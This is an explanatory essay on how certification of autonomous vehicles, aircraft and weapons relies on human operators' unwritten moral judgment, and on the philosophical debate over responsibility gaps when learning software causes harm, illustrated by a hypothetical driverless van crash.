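# Who is accountable when certified autonomous systems make moral judgments

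## What does certification check, and what does it leave to the human operator?

Certification is an independent body's finding that a product, person or organisation meets set rules or standards. Governments rely on it for aircraft, trains, medical equipment and road vehicles because passengers and bystanders can't practically inspect the brakes or the software. For most of its history, certification has dealt with machines that a person operates, but an autonomous system makes its own decisions and acts on them without human supervision or control at the time.

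An autonomous system takes over the operator's physical tasks and some of the operator's moral judgments, meaning choices about whose interests, safety or rights give way when rules conflict or do not settle what to do. A driver makes such a judgment when crossing a solid white line to let an ambulance through, as does a pilot with a dead engine who picks a ploughed field over a busy road. No inspector examined the car or the aeroplane for its ability to make these choices, because the driver and the pilot were there to make them. Once software does the driving or the flying, the old approval does not cover the software's choices, and it becomes unclear who answers for them. How serious this is depends on what certifiers had been leaving to the operator, which was a great deal, with very little of it written down.

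### Basic terms

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) gives definitions that fit most industries. Regulations are the rules, policies and laws that an acknowledged authority sets out to ensure the safe design and operation of systems. One example is the US rule that, as issued in 2016, confined small commercial drones to daylight and twilight. A standard is a document, usually written by a panel of experts, that gives guidance on how to prove compliance. One example is DO-178C, which covers the production of aircraft software. An aviation authority certifies flight software when it accepts the evidence that a manufacturer has assembled under that standard.

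Type approval certifies a design rather than each unit built to it. An authority tests a sample car against rules such as the United Nations regulation on steering equipment, and the manufacturer may then sell every car that matches the sample. In the United States, by contrast, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the regulator intervenes afterwards if it finds non-compliance or a dangerous defect. Licensing certifies a person, for example through a driving test.

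Someone is morally responsible for an outcome when it is fitting to praise or blame them for it, which usually requires that they had some control over it and some knowledge of it. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message is morally responsible, but a driver whose newly serviced brakes fail without warning probably is not. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone entitled to ask, and to face the consequences. A US pilot who breaks a flight rule in an emergency must send the aviation regulator a written report if it requests one. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or, in criminal law, exposure to punishment. A carmaker may be liable for injuries from a faulty part even if none of its employees is to blame. When a careless human driver causes a crash, all three usually apply to the driver, which is why people can use the single word "responsible" for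 all of them in everyday speech.

### A tested machine and a licensed person

Traditionally, inspectors confirm that the machine performs, examiners confirm that the operator can run it, and the operator supplies the judgment. US road law follows this division. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, is responsible for motor vehicles and their equipment, while the states are responsible for the human driver and most other aspects of operation. NHTSA's summary of the two roles lists safety standards and recalls as federal responsibilities, and driver licensing and traffic law as state ones.

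NHTSA advised keeping this division largely unchanged for the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged. But an ADS is equipment that does the driver's job, and neither the federal engineers who test equipment nor the state examiners who test people have traditionally had to assess whether equipment shows good judgment in traffic. In a 2022 joint report, the Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales concluded that once vehicles drive themselves, the law can no longer hold the person at the wheel mainly responsible for road safety, and called for new systems of safety assurance.

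The engineering standards also rely on a driver. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) traces this reliance through the definitions in ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics. The standard defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and a hazard as a potential source of harm from malfunctioning behaviour. Malfunctioning behaviour means failure or unintended behaviour relative to the design intent, so a system that carries out its design intent perfectly counts as safe. This is sensible for a brake, because its design intent has almost no moral content and the driver decides when to press the pedal. But when software decides when to brake, and for whom, an outsider would want to examine the design intent itself.

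The risk ratings in ISO 26262 also take the driver into account. Engineers following the standard rate each hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it, and its controllability, which is roughly the chance that the driver or others involved can still avoid the harm. A hazard that most drivers could avoid by steering or braking requires less engineering effort than one they could not. Koopman and Widen call this rating "potentially problematic" for a vehicle with no crew. That seems an understatement, because much of what the rating measures is missing when there is no driver.

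Their paper identifies four jobs that vehicle engineering has historically left to the driver. One is coping with an open world, where nobody can list every object and event in advance. Another is keeping the machine within its operating limits. A safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, normally holds only for a given environment and has often relied on the operator to stay there, as when a pilot is supposed to avoid extreme weather. An autonomous system has to detect for itself when it has left the conditions it was built for.

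A human driver also responds to what is happening elsewhere on the street. Someone who sees a large building on fire a few blocks ahead may turn off early to keep out of the way. San Francisco's emergency responders reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and fire department reports later raised the count to 74. No one definitively showed that any of these cases injured a person. In many of them, the car had stopped, as designed, because it could not handle the situation safely.

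The remaining job is obeying legal and ethical constraints, which is hard to express as a risk figure. Koopman and Widen imagine a driving system that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. Many people would refuse it even though it would save many lives overall. Someone has to decide whether that trade-off is acceptable, a decision that vehicle designers did not face in this form when humans did the driving. *Rethinking Certification for Higher Trust and Ethical Safeguarding of Autonomous Systems* (Kusnirakova and Buhnova, 2023) states that drivers of human-operated vehicles are themselves responsible for applying the basic rules of safety and morality.

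### What no requirement mentions

Fisher and colleagues observed that little of what the human operator contributes has been written down. Regulators and engineers assume that any trained driver, pilot or operator will behave professionally, but no system requirement specifies what that involves. This omission did no great harm while the operator was human. When software takes over the work, its developers have no specification for the most important part of the job.

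As a remedy, Fisher and colleagues propose looking at how people obtain a licence for the task and working out the software equivalent. Licensing directly examines some qualities, such as a candidate pilot's physical skill in making the fine adjustments needed to land, and their knowledge of procedures and of the rules for each class of airspace. It may also examine what the paper calls ethical normalisation, a grasp of which rules matter more than others. For example, if a drone is about to crash, its remote operator should understand that it is better to tell air traffic control and fly through an electronic boundary around unpopulated land than to respect the boundary and crash into people.

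Even these qualities cannot be tested in software exactly as they are in people. A written exam works for people because their memory is limited, so they have to reason about the subject to answer. Software could store every answer and still be unable to apply any of them. Some checks on people are unnecessary for software, since an examiner does not need to worry that an autopilot is impulsive or responds badly to criticism.

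Examiners never test some of what pilots bring to the job. Pilots know that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts. They can feel that a vibration is wrong, and may recognise a bad sound the first time they hear it. They have common sense and some experience of life. Above all, the certification system depends on the belief that pilots would never crash on purpose, because they want to live, and that operators would not choose to hurt other people.

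That last belief is not always true even of humans. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately flew an airliner into a mountainside and killed all 150 people on board. But such cases are very rare, and an examiner can often see without a test that a candidate lacks ordinary human qualities, for example when the candidate is a child. A regulator can therefore leave self-preservation and goodwill out of the requirements and almost always get them anyway. A regulator can't assume the same of software, which has only the qualities its developers put in or its training produced.

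In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) find the same omission in moral philosophy, whose theories assume that the agent is human and already shares certain common-sense judgments, such as that murder is wrong except in extraordinary circumstances. The paper's example is a puzzle called Cake or Death, in which an agent does not know whether the ethical course is to kill people or to bake them a cake. A human operator already knows the answer, but an engineer building a machine has to decide which judgments of this kind to supply, and there is no agreed list.

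Some of the missing requirements concern plain facts about the world. No rule requires a pilot to keep checking that the aircraft has two wings, but a pilot will notice if one comes off. Aircraft do not carry a sensor for every fault that would be obvious to a human, so software has to infer the loss from other evidence and then avoid any manoeuvre that needs both wings. Fisher and colleagues cite a real case of this sort, Qantas flight 32 in 2010, in which an engine of an Airbus A380 exploded and set off many seemingly unrelated alerts. The pilot worked out what had happened and landed safely.

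Developers who specify only the desired outcome can also get a perverse result. A program whose only task is to keep aircraft from conflicting with one another could succeed by grounding them all. A human controller knows without being told that the point of the job is to let aeroplanes fly. For software, someone has to specify what traffic it must handle, what delays it may impose, and what it must never do.

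Fisher and colleagues offer this list as questions to ask. They did not survey licensing syllabuses to compile it, so it is surely incomplete, but it is persuasive because readers can easily add to it. They looked at standards in rail, aviation, medicine, robotics and road transport and found almost nothing on the subject. *Summarising a Framework for the Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2021) named a single exception at the time, BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots. Other standards that touched on autonomy appeared to be based on one of two assumptions, either that a human operator would always be there to resolve conflicts quickly, or that the system could not really make its own decisions when something unexpected happened.

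### The pilot's power to break the rules

Aviation law clearly defines the human operator's role. Under US rule 14 CFR 91.3, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (eCFR), the pilot in command is directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and has final authority over it. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any rule in Part 91 "to the extent required to meet that emergency". A pilot who does so must send a written report if the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, requests one. The FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015), a chapter of its manual for pilots, adds that a pilot who uses this power to depart from an air traffic control clearance must notify the controllers as soon as possible and obtain an amended clearance.

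The rule doesn't list emergencies or rank which rules give way first, and the pilot also decides how far to depart from them. Legislators could hardly have been more specific, since the power exists for situations that the rule-makers failed to foresee. So open a permission is tolerable because it belongs to an identifiable person who has passed the examinations, is normally on board and will share the consequences, and can explain the decision afterwards in the report. Software could readily depart from a flight rule in an emergency and log that it had done so. But the rule was written for pilots, and it doesn't settle whether a log counts as an explanation or who would face the consequences if the explanation were poor.

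Road law is often less permissive. Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2020 that in Germany a driver may not exceed the speed limit even in a life-threatening situation, on the grounds that one should not endanger one life to save another. A driver taking a dying passenger to hospital can still decide to speed and answer for it later. A manufacturer has to decide in advance, for every car it sells, whether the car will be able to break the limit in such an emergency.

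International law has also relied on a human presence. When Fisher and colleagues wrote, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which harmonises traffic rules among its member states, required that a person always be able to control the vehicle. An amendment in force since 2022 allows an automated driving system to satisfy the requirement for a driver where national law provides for it. This removes a legal obstacle to driverless cars without identifying what the human driver used to contribute.

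### Four stages of delegation

Operators handed over their judgment gradually. Fisher and colleagues describe four stages, beginning with a hammer. Its user understands why it works and controls every blow. The user also knows the rule against hitting people with it, but may decide to break that rule if an attacker threatens their family. The user decides how to operate the tool, whether to follow the rules and when to make an exception.

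In the next stage, the tool is a system of many parts, and the user delegates some basic operations to it. Few drivers could describe what happens between the brake pedal and the wheels of a modern car. They have given up detailed control in return for efficiency, but they still decide when to obey the speed limit and when to ignore it. Certification changed only on the technical side at this stage. According to Kusnirakova and Buhnova, simple tests were enough while cars consisted of mechanical parts, but anti-lock brakes and similar systems made the number of possible test scenarios too large, so regulators added audits of the development process and of the system's functions. They had no reason to audit judgment, because that was still left to the driver. But the driver could lose an understanding of the machine, and an operator who does not know what the automation is doing may be unable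 to overrule it, as the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 showed.

A car that drives itself must also follow the traffic rules, so at the third stage the human delegates rule-following too and handles only the exceptions. Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2020 that developers neither designed nor expected self-driving cars to make decisions in moral situations. If the car broke down somewhere dangerous or met a safety dilemma, responsibility passed back to the human. This is demanding for a person who no longer handles ordinary driving and has to take over when the situation is most difficult.

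At the fourth stage, software replaces the human entirely, so there is no operator to make decisions. In 2020, Fisher and colleagues considered this scenario increasingly realistic. By 2023, driverless taxis were carrying passengers in San Francisco, and many of the incidents Koopman and Widen discuss involve them. Remote staff may help when such a car is stuck, but Koopman and Widen regard this as an interim measure because a company that wants to run very large fleets must minimize human intervention.

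Certifiers could accept the first three stages because a person kept the power to make exceptions. In the fourth stage, the operator loses that power, and the old approval process doesn't assign it to anyone else. In response, Fisher and colleagues propose a three-layer design that separates ordinary rule-following from decisions to depart from the rules, so that engineers can at least examine those decisions.

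### Levels of autonomy

Engineers more often describe the same progression as a scale. The best-known one, from the engineering association SAE International, has six levels for road vehicles. Fisher and colleagues adapted it to other machines and added a "low" level for simple tasks.

| Level | What the human operator still has to do |
|---|---|
| No autonomy | Perform every task |
| Low | Nothing during straightforward tasks, which the system does alone |
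| Assistance | Keep some control, or be ready to take it back at any time |
| Partial | Stay engaged, monitor the system and be prepared to intervene immediately |
| Conditional | Intervene on request; may look away in the meantime |
| High | Nothing under certain circumstances, such as within a set area |
| Full | Nothing at any time |

The scale measures how much attention a person must pay, and this is a poor guide to how much moral judgment the machine exercises. A robot vacuum cleaner operates at the high level, yet its most serious conflict is whether to start during a dinner party. Fisher and colleagues therefore separate the level of autonomy from its scope, the range of things the system does by itself. Designers can trade one for the other. A vacuum cleaner that only avoids obstacles needs little help, while one that also plans its cleaning around the household has a wider scope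 and more chances to need a person. Systems tend to exercise more moral judgment as their scope widens, particularly when they can affect a wider range of people.

Railways have their own scale, which shows more directly where judgment passes from people to software. The international standard for urban rail has five grades of automation. At the fourth, the train drives itself, but an attendant on board looks after passengers, controls the doors and takes over in an emergency. The fifth differs in that the operating company has no staff on the train, so the electronic systems must also handle emergencies.

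### Hazards that nobody has listed

Replacing the operator also disrupts two technical habits of certification, one of which is working from a fixed list of hazards. According to Fisher and colleagues, certifiers often assume that the potential hazards are finite, that experts can identify them all beforehand, and that they will not change over the system's lifetime. If so, a developer can assess each risk, reduce it where necessary and present the result for approval.

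The assumption has worked well where people could keep the surroundings simple. In *Assured Autonomy*, a report on a series of US expert workshops, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) observe that certification is already complicated and costly for airliners and nuclear plants, even though their operators can tightly restrict the environment and humans handle exceptional situations. Operators cannot restrict a city street in this way. Koopman and Widen argue that its hazards may be heavy-tailed, meaning that much of the danger comes from a great many kinds of event, each very rare.

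Suppose, for illustration, that a car meets a dangerous surprise once every 10,000 miles on average. If ten equally common kinds of surprise account for the total, each occurs once per 100,000 miles. A test programme of ten million miles will meet each kind about a hundred times, so engineers can find and fix all ten. If 10,000 equally common kinds account for the same total, each occurs once per 100 million miles, and the chance that the programme meets any particular kind is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. Engineers who fix every problem they saw will have removed less than a tenth of the danger, and the car will still meet a surprise roughly every 11,000 miles.

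Learning can add hazards that engineers would not think to list. Koopman and Widen note that a system trained on too few examples of people in yellow clothing might fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow who is directing traffic, or fail to see a person there at all. Fisher and colleagues add that when a system keeps learning in use, its developers no longer know for certain how it will behave, let alone what it will encounter.

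Human drivers face the same endless supply of rare events and do not always cope; Koopman and Widen acknowledge that people make every type of mistake in their catalogue of robotaxi incidents. But with a licensed driver in the seat, the certifier could accept an incomplete list of these events, because improvising was part of the driver's job. Without a driver, the approval does not cover events missing from the list. Extending the list before release is limited by what Topcu and colleagues call a chicken-or-egg dilemma. These systems cannot be deployed at scale without proper assurance, which cannot be completed without deployment at scale.

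### A certificate granted once

Authorities usually certify a vehicle once, typically when it goes into production, based on a fixed set of tests. Kusnirakova and Buhnova add that people treat the result as binary, so a vehicle either has a valid certificate or does not. According to Koopman and Widen, the car industry presumes that a vehicle is safe on release and treats a safety defect found later as a mistake in development or manufacture, which the maker corrects through a recall.

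One-time certification suits a product that stays the same. A steering column wears with age, but its design is still the one the authority approved. An autonomous vehicle receives new software throughout its life, and the streets around it change too. Kusnirakova and Buhnova examined fourteen automotive standards issued or reconfirmed between 2016 and 2022 to see whether they allowed for these changes. Only seven had measures for updating a certified system without repeating the whole procedure. Under the other seven, it was unclear whether a certificate would remain valid if, say, a country introduced a new type of traffic sign and the manufacturer updated the software to recognise it.

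A human driver learns a new road sign from a leaflet or from watching other cars, without needing a new licence. Human operators had also made up for this gap in the approval system, by keeping an unchanging machine usable as the world changed. Topcu and colleagues conclude that assurance for autonomous systems depends on context and is "not once and for all". Kusnirakova and Buhnova would go further and replace the yes-or-no certificate with a graded one.

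Software updates can change a system's moral judgments as well as its technical performance. A new version might change how much room a car leaves for cyclists, or how readily it crosses a solid line for an ambulance, and a manufacturer can send it to an entire fleet overnight. Human drivers would take years to change their habits that much, and each would have to be persuaded. A standard with no provision for updates does not require anyone outside the company to review the change.

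## Does anyone remain responsible when software makes the judgment?

A change in how a fleet treats solid lines becomes a moral problem when one vehicle crosses a line and hurts somebody. Suppose a driverless delivery van, with a valid certificate and nobody aboard, is on a two-lane street when a cyclist wobbles out in front of it. The van crosses the solid centre line to spare the cyclist and hits an oncoming motorcyclist, who loses a leg. Its brakes, steering and sensors worked as they had in the approval tests. Investigators conclude that hard braking would probably have saved both riders, and that a human driver who swerved like this would have been at fault. The van's software had learned from recorded driving how much a painted line matters when a person is in the way, and no engineer had written a rule telling it to cross.

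The motorcyclist may have a legal claim whether or not anyone deserves the blame a driver would have deserved for the swerve. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a system causes harm that seems to call for blame, but no person deserves it. They have argued for two decades about whether such gaps exist.

### The argument from control and knowledge

The term dates from Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, which starts from the usual requirement that a responsible person have some control over an outcome and some knowledge of it. For ordinary machines, this requirement settles who is responsible in most cases. The manufacturer states in the operating manual what the device will do, which transfers control to the operator, who can now predict its behaviour. The operator is then responsible for the results if the device behaves as specified, and the manufacturer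 is responsible if it does not. The same rule applies to a candle, even though it needs no printed manual. People who burn their house down with a candle are responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

Sometimes nobody has enough control, and then society blames no one and shares the loss. Matthias's example is a technician steering a Mars rover through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the rover falls into a hole, the technician is not at fault. In Matthias's second version, the rover learns from its own camera which terrain is easy to cross, and drives into the hole because of what it learned. The technician gave no command, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the rover picked up the misleading information on Mars.

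The example reflects programmers' gradual loss of control over their software. Someone who writes a program line by line can inspect, explain and correct every instruction, so its errors are the programmer's errors. The programmer of an expert system, which draws conclusions from stored rules, can still read and change the rules but may not know the order in which the system applies them. A neural network stores what it has learned as many numerical weights that nobody can interpret directly, so its designer can only probe it with test cases. If the network also learns by trial and error while in use, the test results go out of date, and it has to make mistakes to improve.

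Matthias concludes that people have less control over learning systems and less knowledge of how they will behave, so no one can fairly be blamed for some of the harm these systems cause. He says society must either give them up, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

Two of Matthias's footnotes matter for certification. The first accepts that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a risky system without proper warning, but treats this as separate from responsibility for what the system then does. His critics later built their case on the manufacturer's responsibility for the sale. The second footnote considers statistical assurance. A maker might show that 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their optimal performance, but this does not rule out any particular error, and Matthias does not think it usefully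 answers the question of responsibility. The van's maker would probably offer the authority this kind of evidence, expressed as crashes per million miles.

Matthias's argument fits best when a machine keeps learning in use. A manufacturer that trains its driving software before release and then keeps it fixed can at least test the version that will be on the road. It still can't interpret the software's weights or foresee every situation on the road, so it has less knowledge and control than a brake maker, but it has a good deal of both. Matthias's argument requires so little knowledge and control that blaming the manufacturer would be unfair, and he doesn't say how little that is.

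### Sparrow's process of elimination

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reached a similar conclusion by ruling out the candidates for responsibility one at a time. In his example, an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It has reasons for the attack, such as the burden of guarding prisoners, but they do not justify it, and a human who did the same would face a war crimes charge.

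The programmers deserve blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, the buyers took on the risk. The weapon is also autonomous partly because it can make choices its programmers didn't expect. Sparrow argues that blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer seems a better candidate for responsibility, because an officer who orders an artillery barrage answers for the shells that miss. Sparrow accepts this comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But a shell does not select its target, and the more a weapon does so, the more the officer answers for decisions outside their control.

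The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that a thing can be responsible only if people could punish it, and that punishment requires suffering of a kind that would move us. We would also have to feel that we had wronged the machine, and owed it compensation, if we found out it was innocent. No existing weapon comes close to meeting these conditions. He concludes that deploying autonomous weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths in it.

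This last step is hard to apply to roads, because people accept that some fatal crashes are nobody's fault without concluding that driving is unethical. The process of elimination still applies, and the candidates for responsibility are the van's programmers, the company that runs it and the van itself.

### Making a judgment without being a moral agent

How far the elimination succeeds depends on what "autonomous" means. Saying that software makes a moral judgment may mean only that its output determines whose safety takes priority, with no person deciding at the time. The van made a judgment in this sense. That does not imply the much stronger claim that the software is a moral agent, something that can understand moral reasons and deserve blame for ignoring them.

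There are good reasons to doubt that the machine itself can be responsible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, holds that blame makes sense only for something that blame can affect, physically or mentally, and that present-day machines do not qualify, though it leaves open whether future ones might. Even a machine that could feel would not be responsible for that reason alone, since dogs feel pain and nobody holds a dog morally responsible for knocking over a vase. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) goes further, arguing that a robot with every capacity of a moral agent would still lack the necessary autonomy because of how it acquired those capacities.

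Danaher (2022) reports in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that the philosopher Christian List thinks it plausible to treat some AI systems like group agents, of which a company is the usual example, and to assign them a form of moral and legal responsibility. But a company can apologise, pay and change its ways through the people in it. The van's software could do these things only through the company that runs it, which is already a candidate for blame.

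Nyholm (2017) proposes that automated cars have a fairly sophisticated kind of agency, but that they exercise it in collaboration with the people who start, supervise and manage what they do. On this view, seeing the car as acting on its own is a mistake, and much of the worry about responsibility gaps comes from it.

Sparrow's comparison with parents looks weaker once the two claims are separated. Parents stop answering for their grown children because the children have become able to answer for themselves, but the van can't answer for itself. Its makers therefore can't excuse themselves by pointing to another agent who made the choice. Their only excuse is what they could not know or control. Sparrow anticipates something like this and compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too young to be responsible. Yet people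 severely blame the adults who send children to fight, and recruiting children under fifteen is itself a war crime. If the comparison holds, it suggests that responsibility for the van's choices falls more heavily on those who put it on the road.

### Many hands

Many people are involved in putting a van on the road, so when something goes wrong it can be hard to work out how much responsibility each of them bears. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, and it is much older than learning software. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* illustrates it with the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member was asleep and had left the doors open, nobody checked them, the ship was already unstable, and its designers had not fitted a warning light. Several people were responsible for the disaster,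 whereas in a true responsibility gap no amount of investigation would find anyone to blame.

The two problems can occur together. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) lists the parties behind an automated vehicle, including the carmaker, a firm that supplies its digital systems, another that supplies the machine learning, drivers whose recorded trips became training data, a standards agency, a traffic regulator and a licensing body. In the van's case, one firm might have built the part that detected the motorcycle a little late, and another the part that chose the swerve. Each might have met its own specification. If each had a legitimate excuse, nobody would be to blame for a crash with many causes, even though no single component was very hard to understand.

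Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reject Matthias's view that learning machines created the responsibility gap, because bureaucracies and corporations could already do harm for which no individual was to blame. Learning software adds opacity and unpredictability, so more of the people involved can honestly say they did not know.

### From an unwritten rule to an injured motorcyclist

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) traces the trouble back to the design stage. The first problem it describes is the semantic gap, the difference between what designers want a system to do, much of which they never state, and the explicit specification from which they build it. One of the paper's examples is crossing a solid line to get round an obstacle. Human drivers do this when it makes sense, and other road users expect them to, but nobody has worked out how to specify when it makes sense.

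Burton and colleagues attribute the gap to the complexity of the system and its surroundings, and to the transfer of human judgment to software. Machine learning allows software to learn behaviour that nobody could specify, but the maker must still show that this behaviour matches an intention it never managed to write down.

This creates a responsibility gap. The van's maker had the relevant kind of control only if the swerve reflected the maker's intention, and the relevant knowledge only if it understood what a van ought to do in such a case. A maker that never settled its own intention can't fully meet either condition. Burton and colleagues add that negligent ignorance is no excuse, so a maker that didn't bother to ask is still to blame. Their third gap, in liability, is the risk that the injured person bears the loss, partly because software is not a legal person and can't commit a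 legal wrong.

They suggest narrowing the responsibility gap with a method the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. People who understand both the technology and city driving would judge a range of borderline cases, many of them generated in simulation. They would compare these judgments with their principles and with what is technically feasible, then revise the judgments and principles until they fit together. For the van, they might have agreed that it should brake first and cross the line only when the other lane is clear. The maker would then have an intention to answer for. The authors acknowledge that the method does not cover harm from events after the design stage.

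Burton and colleagues treat moral responsibility as a single kind of responsibility with two conditions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide it into four kinds, each of which can fail separately. The first is culpability, or being open to blame for wrongdoing. The van's case has a culpability gap if everyone involved took reasonable care and nobody could have predicted or prevented the swerve. Matthias wrote about this kind of gap.

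Moral accountability is people's duty to explain their reasons to one another. The motorcyclist will want to know why the van came across the line. A driver could have answered, even if only by admitting to panic. The fleet manager who visits the hospital may only be able to say that the software rated the manoeuvre as best, and the engineers may have little to add. This gap in accountability remains even if nobody did anything wrong.

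Public accountability is the duty of public bodies to explain their actions to a forum that can question and judge them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci observe that when governments automate decisions, discretion moves from officials who deal with citizens to programmers and data analysts, often in private firms that may refuse to disclose how their systems work. In the similar case of the van, a legislature can ask the transport authority why it allows vehicles to cross solid lines, but the true answer may be that the authority never decided the matter and the behavior came from a contractor's training data.

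Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to prevent harm and promote shared values. It can fail in two ways. An engineering manager may not recognise the duty, sincerely believing that oncoming motorcyclists are the safety department's concern. Or the manager may recognise it but lack the training, authority or courage to delay a release. This responsibility gap existed long before the crash, and closing it might have saved the motorcyclist's leg.

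Closing one gap may leave the others open. If the maker could reconstruct exactly why the van swerved, it could give the motorcyclist a proper explanation, but that explanation might show that nobody was culpable.

Software agents raise a further difficulty because they can act in someone's name, whereas the van did not speak for the person whose parcel it carried. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) applies the four gaps to programs built on generative AI and draws attention to "proxy gaps", in which a program may represent a user who neither understands how it produced its output nor fully controls it. When an agent sends an email or agrees to a contract on someone's behalf, other people will naturally hold that person to it.

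### The case that there is no gap

Many philosophers think Matthias and Sparrow should have looked for responsibility in the decision to release an unpredictable machine. The van's maker could not predict the swerve, but it knew that it could not fully predict the van's behaviour. It still chose to release the van, when it could have tested it longer, restricted it to quieter streets or not released it. Those who knowingly impose a risk on others are responsible for that risk, even when they can't say where or when the harm will occur.

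In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) defines a responsibility gap as a case in which a system's autonomy is the reason nobody can justly be blamed for what it did. He then imagines an engineer who sends out a highly autonomous vehicle without trying to foresee or reduce the dangers, and it injures bystanders. She is plainly to blame, even though she could not have predicted what it would do. So are people who are reckless or who want the harm to happen. A gap can therefore arise only where everyone acted with due care and without malice.

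Königs credits others with the same observation about negligence, including Johannes Himmelreich in 2019, and Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer in 2018. He counts them among those who deny that responsibility gaps emerge, whereas he leaves the question open. But he challenges anyone who believes in gaps to describe human conduct that would be blameworthy if it led an ordinary machine to do damage, but blameless if the machine were autonomous. He thinks nobody has yet done so.

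People who believe in responsibility gaps can use Himmelreich's definition, as Königs reports it. A gap exists if a very limited agent does something for which no one is responsible, but for which a human would have been responsible. Königs objects that the comparison is too vague, because one can always imagine a human who did the same thing with an excuse. The van's case avoids this problem because the investigators found that a driver who swerved like this would have been at fault.

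Suppose a fleet of ten thousand automated vans each drives 50,000 miles a year, for a total of 500 million miles. If human drivers would injure someone with a wrongful swerve once every 5 million miles, and the software does so once every 10 million, automation cuts these injuries from about 100 a year to about 50. The maker knows before release to expect about 50, but can't know where they will happen or who will be hurt. A driver would have been to blame for each of the 100 or so injuries under human driving, whereas the 50 or so caused by the software all follow from a single, apparently good decision to release it.

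The sceptics are right that the maker answers for that decision. It has to justify the risk, and it is to blame for the resulting injuries if it cut corners. If it took every reasonable care, the sceptics regard the remaining fifty as accidents. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a version of this view by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being at fault. Society accepts this as long as engineers have reduced the overall risk, kept the risk to each individual low and made failures as rare as technology allows. Simpson and Müller would apply the same standard to autonomous machines.

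Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comes close to assuming what it has to prove. Courts and engineers have a reasonably settled idea of due care in building a bridge, but lawyers are arguing about whether anyone can set such a standard for learning systems. The reply has force because nobody can yet say with confidence whether the van's maker was careful, but regulators could change that by agreeing on a standard.

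I-beams and bridges also do not choose between people. When a driver swerved into a motorcyclist, people blamed the maker for a bad part and the driver for a bad choice. The fifty swerves are bad choices by the standard applied to drivers, but there is no longer a driver to answer for them. This kind of harm used to come with someone to blame and no longer does, even when everyone has been careful. That gap is much narrower than the one Matthias described, and it does not quite meet Königs's challenge, because the maker's conduct is no more excusable than it would be with an ordinary machine.

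Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, would deny even this. In Danaher's summary, Tigard argues that if responsibility for the swerve can be traced to people, they are responsible and there is no gap. If it can't, and the machine is not a fitting target either, the demand for someone to blame is mistaken, so there is still no gap. The second half of the argument persuades only those who already think people should drop the demand. It also has no bearing on the motorcyclist's wish for an explanation, which is reasonable whoever is or isn't to blame. Tigard appears to accept this, since according to *Find the Gap* he favours creative ways of making such systems more answerable to the people they affect, while recognising that machines can't answer as moral agents.

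*Find the Gap* raises a different objection to Matthias. People often act without full knowledge or control, because they are tired, distracted or ignorant of their own motives, and others hold them responsible anyway. The paper defends this practice by arguing that it helps make people more responsible in future. That is a good reason to hold the van's makers firmly to account even when their knowledge was incomplete. It gives less reason to hold the van itself responsible, because resenting the van does not make it more considerate.

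### Whether an absence of blame matters

Even if some responsibility gaps are real, they may not matter much. Many fear that people who can't be blamed will stop taking care. Königs answers that gaps arise only where people have taken care, so the careless still face blame, punishment and claims for compensation. His answer is convincing but incomplete, because the incentive to take care is only as strong as the standard people must meet. If an approval authority sets a low standard, a company can take few precautions and remain blameless.

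In 2016 Danaher identified another danger, which he called a retribution gap. As Königs describes it, people want to see someone suffer for a serious wrong, and with autonomous machines there may be no suitable person to punish. Danaher feared that this would damage trust in the legal system, or that people would look for scapegoats. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, warns that unless organisations assign responsibility explicitly, blame tends to fall on the operator closest to the system. In the van's case, that operator might be a remote assistant watching a dozen screens. Königs has little sympathy with the desire for retribution and sees no reason to cater to it.

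In *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, Champagne replies to Königs that a responsibility gap nobody need worry about makes as little sense as a calamity that bothers no one. This objection is about wording, and Königs could drop the word "gap" without changing his view. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes a similar change, arguing that the concept is defective and should be replaced by two more precise ones, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments.

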